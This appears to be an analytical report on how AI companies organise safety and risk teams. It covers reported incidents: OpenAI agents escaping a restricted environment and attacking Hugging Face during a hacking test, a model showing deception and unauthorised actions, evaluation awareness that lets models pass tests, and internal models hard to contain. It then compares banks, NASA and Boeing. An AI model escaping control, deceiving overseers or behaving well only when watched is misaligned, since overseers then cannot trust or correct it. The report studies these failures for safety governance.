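| OpenAI training, September 2026 | An escape from a restricted environment; odd conduct on government sites | Partly OpenAI | Not named | No end date given | Unknown |
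| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions | OpenAI's researchers | Not named; Jain explained it | October launch dropped | A major upgrade |

The two training pauses followed real incidents. Such pauses are useful, but they are closer to reaction than foresight. The Mythos Preview, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra cases are better evidence that companies can anticipate harm, because in each one a test result changed the company's plans before the model had done the harm in question.

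### Restraint after a reorganisation

OpenAI slowed Astra about a week after it divided up the work of Preparedness, the team whose framework set the Critical threshold. More than two months after putting its safety staff under a research executive, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both cases count against the claim that a company stops showing restraint once it absorbs its risk team. The GPT-4o case also weakens that claim, because OpenAI put a launch date ahead of testing while the team was still separate.

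An invented example gives a rough sense of how strong this evidence is. Suppose a company whose restraint is intact would slow a model like Astra 80% of the time. A company whose restraint had weakened might still do so 50% of the time, because it would have a written rule to follow and a recent scandal to recover from. Someone who started at 50% should be about 62% confident, after seeing Astra slowed, that OpenAI's restraint had survived the reorganisation. A second decision of the same kind would raise that to 72% if the two were independent, but they were related, so the figure should be somewhat lower.

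Given the attention the scandal drew, OpenAI might have slowed down under almost any organisational structure. House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers about rogue agents, according to The Next Web, and Hugging Face's chief executive wanted a law requiring companies to disclose such attacks.

A week is also too short for a reorganisation to have done much damage. The thresholds and many of the tests already existed, and the people who knew how to use them were still at the company. If Rasmussen's account of drift is right, the effects would appear later, as the tests become outdated and nobody has the job of replacing them. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore a better test of that account than Astra, although two months is also a short time.

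The biggest gap is that nobody has said who made the August decision. OpenAI published its posts under the company's name. If Jain recommended the slowdown and her managers in research agreed, that would be good evidence for integration. If the board's Safety and Security Committee insisted on it over their objections, that would be evidence for an independent body with the power to stop a launch. If Altman decided by himself, the next decision depends on his mood and the competition.

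### An outside check at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports explain its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to argue with it. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave the verdict of METR, the evaluation organisation. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. It thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

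They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because current models aren't very capable, the margin of safety will shrink with every better model unless the safeguards improve at least as fast.

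The review was a fairly light check. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut parts of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Although METR had better access, it disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move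 faster.

Readers therefore had to take more on trust in November than in October, though METR knew more. That is probably worthwhile as long as METR stays willing to disagree in public, as it did about the threshold.

Timing is a harder problem. METR's doubt about the threshold became public 113 days after the models' date, long enough for a company to have launched the next generation. METR does test some models before deployment, but quickly. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. Using other evidence as well, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

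Outside review may so far have improved companies' arguments more than it has changed their launches. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review of an earlier risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the report's public text.

### Risks nobody looked for

Every case in this section began when someone found a risk. If nobody tests for a danger, nothing prompts a dispute over the launch date or a delay, and the company's record looks clean.

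Suppose two companies each plan to launch ten models, and each model has one serious flaw. The first company's testers look for eight of the flaws, find six and get four launches delayed for repairs. The second company's testers look for only two, find both and get both launches delayed. The second company acts on all its findings and the first on only two thirds of its own, but the first launches six flawed models and the second launches eight.

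Something like this happened before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which most people would have considered a safety measure rather than a danger, and for months OpenAI had no finding to act on.

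Good tests don't solve this, because their designers mostly look for problems they have seen before. OpenAI wrote its tempting-target tests after the attack they imitate. Six days after launching GPT-6 Astra, it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to make clear that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also told readers to take account of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test would also show no failures.

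The bias can also run the other way, because companies choose which delays to announce, and a model the public has never heard of can slip by three months without anyone outside the company noticing. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision only after a newspaper had reported it. Google DeepMind has no comparable public case. It may have found nothing serious, ignored what it found, or fixed problems early and quietly, which is what integration is supposed to achieve.

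The effects of absorption are hard to judge from release decisions alone, because a company that stops looking for distant risks should have fewer findings and therefore fewer delays, which would look like improvement from outside. The evidence from OpenAI suggests that specialists divided by subject can still stop a model's release over a danger that already has a threshold and a test. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch dangers not yet listed, which a central team with time to think might be more likely to notice.

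A company could make its record easier to interpret by publishing what it searched for before each launch and how many working days it spent, including on searches that found nothing. Some of those days would have to go to testing that isn't aimed at a particular danger.

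## What staff say: resignations, dismissals and interview studies

Companies choose which delays and test results to publish, so much of what outsiders know about the arguments before a launch comes from people who were there. Some made public statements when they resigned or lost their jobs, and others described their work to academic researchers, usually anonymously. Outsiders can compare a public statement with other records because they know which company it is about, but its author chose to speak and may have a grievance. Interviews also include people who stayed, though readers can't tell which company did what.

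### Resignations from Leike to Sharma

Jan Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities when he left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes his statement that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders for some time. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do and that it was committed to doing it, but he didn't address the complaint about compute.

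Aaronson, a member of Leike's team who was still at OpenAI, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation had shocked him. Aaronson was on a two-year leave that was due to end that summer, and he planned to spend his last months at OpenAI on safety work such as watermarking, which marks AI-written text so that software can detect it. He evidently thought he could still do something useful there after the merger.

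In October 2024, Miles Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* quotes him as saying he could "be more effective externally". OpenAI said it supported his decision to leave and was grateful for his work. Nothing in this exchange shows that the company had under-resourced his team.

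Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, resigned soon afterwards. Futurism printed part of her message to colleagues, in which she said some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. She named Brundage's exit and the closure of AGI Readiness among her reasons. Her statement is good evidence of how the closure affected a colleague, but not independent evidence of why OpenAI closed the team. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced his departure in January 2025 and warned about the whole industry, calling the race to AGI a "very risky gamble".

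Mrinank Sharma's letter of February 2026 is the vaguest of the group. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic, and that staff there faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He named no decision, budget or team. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

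Sharma's letter is weak evidence by itself, but it matters more because it came from the company whose risk teams have had the steadiest record. Tech Brew read the departures at several AI companies that month as a sign that employees were struggling to balance safety against the need for revenue, though it acknowledged that high turnover is normal at big technology companies.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

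David Robinson gave the most developed argument, in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that such failures were tolerable while they were small, but that their scale grows as systems become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*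 (2026) reported that he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing as an example.

Suppose, for illustration, that lessons from each launch cut the chance of a serious failure by a fifth, while greater capability makes each failure 50% more damaging. Expected damage then rises by 20% per launch, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. By the twelfth launch, it would be more than seven times as high as at the first, even though a serious failure would be less than one-eleventh as likely. If the lessons cut the chance by 40% instead, expected damage would fall by 10% per launch. So Robinson is right if the growth in damage per failure outweighs the drop in the chance of failure, and a long run without accidents doesn't prove him wrong.

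Robinson thought the cause was OpenAI's culture. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thought the problem wasn't a missing rule. He blamed the recent mistakes on how quickly and flexibly people worked. He wrote that such a company was "no place to grow artificial minds" that might be smarter than people, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He wanted labs to work as nuclear plants and airlines do, with careful planning and several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake couldn't lead to disaster.

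Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as writing that AI companies did not have the experience to do this, "but other people do". He also argued that the industry had not defined alignment, let alone achieved it, and that models were getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. This last point makes trial and error look even worse, because if a model behaves well during the trial and badly afterwards, the company has no error to learn from until the damage is done.

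OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Its decision that same week to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence in its favour, but its two training pauses came after incidents and look like the trial and error Robinson complained about.

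A harder objection is that the industries Robinson held up as models learned much of this from accidents. Their engineers also understood wings and reactors far better than anyone understands a frontier model, so a careful planner at an AI company might add protections against the wrong failures. Robinson could answer that this is a reason to wait, as he did argue that companies should do more safety research before they develop more capable systems.

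His account doesn't favour either a separate team or embedded specialists, because both would have trouble at a company that, as he put it, "sprints from one launch to the next".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A week later they published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The table combines the letter with what each of them said separately.

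| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Alignment evaluations, and agreements between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
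| Wang | Program manager who co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | Access to an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the details.

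In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their own work. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them.

Both sides could be telling the truth. An outside auditor needs information that a company's confidentiality rules cover, so a researcher could break a rule while doing an assigned job in good faith. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, took a middle position. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports his view that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that whether such a drastic step was justified depends heavily on the type of information. It would also help to know which written rule the three broke and whether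 OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from others. A company could publish the rule even if it may have good reasons to keep personnel files private.

The dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord at the White House that included a commitment to work with an outside evaluator, as Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Koch and his two co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they have an interest in the dispute. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about what the researchers did.

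In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Superalignment, in April 2024 for alleged leaking. He later said he had shared a document about safety planning with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts, and that the company had earlier warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. The two disputes about sharing documents with outside researchers suggest either that OpenAI left its rules on this unclear for more than two years, or that the rules were strict and safety staff kept breaking them.

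The letter's signatories write that until their dismissal staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI encouraged them to use outside experts. The July merger had put the company's safety teams under a research executive more than two months earlier, so their account is a point in favour of integration, though perhaps not an intended one. The signatories had every reason to be critical, but praising the old norms also helped their case that they had followed them. They also treat the Safety Advisory Group as one of the bodies still responsible for overseeing safety, which OpenAI's August account of its structure had left unclear.

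The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end METR's work or limit outside auditors. OpenAI didn't end the work, and on 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would place assessors inside the company. But the fear of tighter limits had some basis. Researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the pilot fell far short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators access like that of employees.

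### Fears among people who stayed

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others said that training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

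OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. Neither response contradicts the main claim.

The word "many" is a weakness, since it could mean 30 people or half the research staff. But employees who want their shares to rise have little to gain from telling a reporter that the next product may be unfit to sell, so their statement deserves more weight than the same words from a competitor. It also suggests that knowledge of a danger can spread widely inside a company without a separate risk team, though it doesn't show whether anybody with that knowledge can change the training schedule.

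Some staff have spoken openly as a group. According to the three dismissed researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, a title that uses a term Wang had coined. A company can dismiss three people much more easily than 394, so collective statements may be the best source on what current employees think. But they have to be general enough for everyone to sign, so they are unlikely to reveal how much compute one team got.

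### What contracts and the law keep quiet

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company even truthfully, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up shares worth about $1.7 million. After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company then released most former employees from the agreements.

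Such terms make silence poor evidence that a former employee was satisfied. William Saunders left Superalignment in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked why. That September he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI. The silence of other people who left before May 2024 may not mean they were satisfied either.

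Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024 and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Confidentiality agreements also limit what staff can say. Most employers have good reasons for these agreements, but they can cover the figures that would settle an argument about resources.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they cover reports of illegal acts, and many dangers from AI were not yet illegal. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting activities that the employee has reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger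 to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a problem may not be covered. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protection doesn't cover talking to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

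If an employee sues under SB 53 and shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Korbak and Balesni would probably have trouble using this law, based on the facts they have published. They describe contact with outside organisations, and don't claim that OpenAI punished them for reporting a specific catastrophic danger to an official or a manager. Robinson's complaint about a culture of haste might not qualify either. A report that a risk team had lost a third of its compute would not qualify unless the company had made a promise about that compute in its published framework or misled the public about it. The law is therefore more useful to staff who can already identify a danger than to those who can see that their company is losing its ability to find one.

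### Interviews with ethics staff

Academic interviews add accounts from people who never made the news. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for people who manage ethical problems across a technology company. They found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented engineers can work out the answers themselves, that a technical tool or procedure can solve most problems, and that a company can do only as much as the market allows. An ethics owner who turned a hard question into a checklist could get people to listen, but the checklist might leave out what made the question hard.

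Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) conducted 26 semi-structured interviews at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Many interviewees said that their organisations acted on ethical problems mainly after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. They also struggled to show results, because the usual measures of a product's success didn't capture their work, and performance reviews often gave them little credit for it. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, later led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, which Twitter cut in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company.

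*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics, is the study that most closely matches the history of AI risk teams. It found three main obstacles. Launch schedules took priority over ethical questions. Companies set numerical goals, and ethics was hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also meant that people lost the contacts and knowledge they needed to persuade product teams. Interviewees without formal authority relied on those contacts, so they could have to start again after each reorganisation.

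Staff who raised problems took a personal risk, and people from marginalised groups felt this risk most. The study describes the companies' policies, practices and results as "decoupled", Meyer and Rowan's term for structures that organisations keep for show.

The same pressure can affect staff who don't specialise in ethics. Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21 for *It's about power* (2023). Some had tried to act on ethical concerns, but their employers' incentives and their own worries about money or immigration status limited what they could do.

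The finding about launches probably applies to long-term risk teams, because it depends on the company's schedule and not on the subject of the work. The finding about reorganisation probably applies too. An alignment researcher with a separate project may lose less when a team is broken up than an adviser whose job is persuading others, but evaluators need to know which engineer can get them an unreleased model.

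The findings on metrics apply less evenly. A cyber evaluator can now point to a score and a written threshold, which most of the ethics staff lacked. Someone looking for dangers nobody has listed is worse off than the ethics staff, who could at least show a manager a biased result from a product already on sale.

The largest difference is in personal risk. Well-known alignment researchers have usually found other work quickly after leaving, as Leike did, while the ethics interviewees had fewer openings. But staff at frontier developers may have far more money tied up in their employer's shares, so they may risk more of their wealth by speaking out, especially if they fear that the company can restrict when they sell.

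### Who speaks and who doesn't

People who resign in protest are not typical employees. Imagine a company with 100 safety staff, 20 of whom think it badly neglects risk. Within a year, half of those 20 leave, and half of those who leave speak publicly. Of the other 80, a tenth leave, and a tenth of those speak publicly. The public would hear five critical statements and about one favourable one, though four fifths of the staff didn't share the criticism. If the company then made its critics sign non-disparagement agreements, the five critical statements might fall to one even if nothing inside the company had improved.

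The number of critical statements is therefore a poor measure of staff opinion. Their content is more useful, because a specific claim about a refused request or a shortened test is true or false regardless of who makes it.

Money can bias testimony for or against a company. Current and former staff who own shares have a reason to keep quiet, while someone who joins a competitor, as Leike did, may benefit from looking principled at their former employer's expense. 爱范儿 reports that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Such disclosure would be sensible, but large holdings wouldn't necessarily mean a critic is dishonest, since wealth also makes people freer to speak.

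The same account can also be counted several times. Reuters, Bloomberg and AFP all reported Robinson's essay, but their reports should count as one account. The sources who told Kahn about Superalignment's compute shortage knew about the same team as Leike, and some may have learned of the shortage from each other. Campbell's decision depended partly on Brundage's. The table is meant to allow for this overlap.

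| Claim | People who support it | Independence of the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Launch schedules crowd out safety work | Leike, Robinson, staff who tested GPT-4o, ethics interviewees | High: different years, jobs and companies |
| OpenAI kept Superalignment short of compute | Leike and about six anonymous sources | Moderate to low: all describe one team |
| Reorganisation disrupts risk work | Campbell and ethics interviewees | Moderate: few accounts from long-term risk staff |
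| OpenAI limited what researchers could publish | Brundage and Kokotajlo | Moderate: two people in related jobs |
| Raising concerns or working with outsiders can cost people their jobs | The three dismissed researchers, Aschenbrenner, an engineer suing xAI, ethics interviewees | Separate cases, but the reasons for the dismissals are disputed |
| OpenAI lacked experience from safety-critical industries | Robinson | A single account |

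The claim about launches has the best support, partly because an executive on the other side of the argument accepted some of it. In July 2026 Mark Chen gave the shorter time between releases as a reason for merging safety into research. Leike and Robinson thought the pace itself needed to change, but all three agreed that it was a problem.

The evidence of a compute shortage is weaker but still fairly persuasive, since Leike complained publicly and OpenAI has never released figures to contradict him. This evidence applies to one team in 2023 and 2024. None of the later leavers discussed here has given a comparable account of compute at Preparedness or the merged safety organisation, so we can't assume the shortage continued.

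The dismissals are harder to judge. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for each one, its refusal to explain the rule could still make other researchers more cautious with METR. A survey of OpenAI's safety staff could measure that effect if an outside body ran it and kept the answers anonymous. It would be most useful if it included everyone who worked on a risk team on a given date, whether they later left, moved to research or stayed.

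Robinson's claim about missing experience would be the easiest for OpenAI to answer. The company could publish how many of its safety staff have worked in aviation, nuclear power or a similar field, and whether any of them can stop a training run.

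## What banks, NASA and Boeing show about independent risk functions

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from industries that already manage catastrophic risk. Those industries also offer better evidence about risk teams than AI companies do. Researchers can compare dozens or even hundreds of banks, while there are too few frontier AI developers for statistical comparison. NASA and Boeing are single cases, but official investigators read their emails and test records and questioned their staff after fatal accidents.

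### Banks that gave risk officers power

A bank's chief risk officer monitors risk across the whole company. Most large American banks had one before the 2008 financial crisis, yet some lost far more than others. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether the risk officer's standing helped explain the difference. They studied 72 listed banks that held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007.

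The study's index combined six facts about each bank. Four concerned the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person ranked as an executive and was among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average. The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year.

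On those days the average bank's shares fell by 4.7%. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had between 5% and 13% less tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical model. That would reduce the fall on a bad day to between about 4.1% and 4.4%, a modest improvement. Banks with a higher score before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. In ordinary years their shares did no better than other banks', so investors had little reason to ask for a strong risk officer in time for a crisis.

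*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 according to whom the risk officer reported to, allowing for differences such as size and capital. Compared with banks that had neither reporting line, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board and about 28 points lower at those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

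A 52-point gap is large for a difference in reporting line alone, and it comes from very few banks. Of the 85 banks in the comparison, seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had beaten expectations by 80 points, the other six would have beaten them by an average of about 15 points, compared with 24 for all seven. The result supports giving risk officers direct access to the board, but the sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of the benefit.

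The same study found no benefit from simply having a risk committee. It estimated that having one was associated with a return about 31 points lower, and each meeting per year with a return about 5 points higher. A committee would therefore have to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower return, but the average one met about four times. These estimates are too rough to determine how often a committee should meet, but they suggest that an inactive one offers no protection.

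### Did the risk officers cause the caution?

A cautious bank may both appoint a strong risk officer and make fewer risky loans, in which case the officer would be a sign of the bank's caution and might add little to it. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen them any more than other banks did, so their appetite for risk seems to have persisted after the crisis.

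The two economists tried to separate the explanations. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture. They also predicted each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size, reasoning that a new risk officer at one bank shouldn't directly affect losses at another. The link with lower tail risk held in both tests. But banks of similar size face similar regulators and markets, so the second test isn't conclusive, and the economists thought both explanations were partly true. Aebi and colleagues concluded that they had no valid test of this kind.

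The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better experiment. It required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied. Risk fell after the law passed, but the study found no sign that the new committees caused the fall. It found weak evidence that new risk officers increased risk.

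They also compared banks just above and just below the size limits and again found no effect. In the later version of the study, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) reported that they couldn't run this test for risk officers because too few banks were near the $50 billion limit. They still found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk.

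The two sets of results are compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing a risk function had, while the law mostly required that it exist. Similarly, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks that set up a committee voluntarily had lower risk, especially if its members had relevant expertise, while banks that the law forced to set one up did not. The original problem remains, since a bank that volunteers for oversight may already be more careful. But the findings are a reason not to expect much from a rule that only requires a company to create a position.

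Appointing risk officers can lead a company to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines why banks bought more new and untested derivatives after appointing them. It suggests that the officers favoured these products because they sought the highest return for a given level of risk, and that trading managers policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for doing so. An AI company could have a similar problem if its engineers worried less about risk because it had a risk team.

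A risk officer with influence may not use it to say no. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some risk officers who wanted to be expert advisers on important decisions and others who wanted formal control through the bank's performance targets. Two banks with the same organisation chart could therefore have quite different risk functions.

Outside pressure also seems to matter. In 2018 Congress relaxed its oversight of some large banks. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) found that those banks then became riskier and posed a greater danger to the wider financial system. Their profits and market values also rose, so their shareholders benefited.

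### Columbia and the safety staff who kept quiet

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers who feared serious damage tried three times to get images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation and culture were as responsible for the accident as the foam.

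Safety staff attended the relevant meetings and said very little. The board thought money was part of the reason. The shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety work, so safety staff depended on the managers whose decisions they were supposed to question. The programme manager was responsible for cost, schedule and safety.

NASA had received a similar warning after the Challenger disaster in 1986, when a presidential commission criticised what it called a silent safety programme. NASA responded by setting up a new safety office at its headquarters, but the office had no direct authority over safety staff at the field centres, who still relied on the centres and programmes for funding. In 2003, the Columbia investigators found that NASA had never carried out what the commission intended.

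By then NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. This is close to the drift Rasmussen described, with the added difficulty that each safe landing seemed to prove the sceptics wrong.

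The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority. It would set engineering standards, decide alone whether to waive them, judge which events counted as anomalies, and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

This proposal doesn't fit neatly on either side of the argument about separation and integration. The board complained that safety engineering was cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence design. It wanted skilled engineers with their own money and the power to refuse a waiver, which is different from a larger office of inspectors. One of its models was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the submarine Thresher in 1963. The Navy has lost only one submarine since then, and that one had not gone through the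 programme's certification. (The board chose its models because they had succeeded, so they don't show how often such programmes fail.)

NASA adopted the proposal and in 2005 gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers at the field centres. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon moved most of it to the centres' ordinary engineering managers. These managers still had a line of appeal separate from the shuttle programme, but they were not the self-contained body that the board had described. The change brought the authority closer to the engineering work but made it somewhat less independent.

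The revised arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer and the head of safety both said that it should not fly until NASA had fixed another part of the tank that could shed foam. Griffin overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Both men accepted this and did not appeal. Discovery flew safely in July. They hadn't stopped the launch, but it was clear who had objected and who had taken responsibility, which had not been clear with the foam that hit Columbia.

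The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia without losing another crew are limited evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 67% chance of completing 22 more safely. NASA also redesigned the tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so it isn't possible to say how much the new authority contributed.

### Boeing's engineers and their managers

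Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading led a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had approved the aircraft, but it let some employees on Boeing's payroll check parts of the design on its behalf.

The House Transportation Committee's final report in September 2020 described a serious failure in the system that let Boeing employees represent the FAA. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences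 of reporting it.

Boeing's ordinary engineers reported mainly to the business managers of the aircraft they worked on and only secondarily to the company's chief engineer. A manager with a deadline could therefore influence the career of an engineer who found a problem that would delay delivery.

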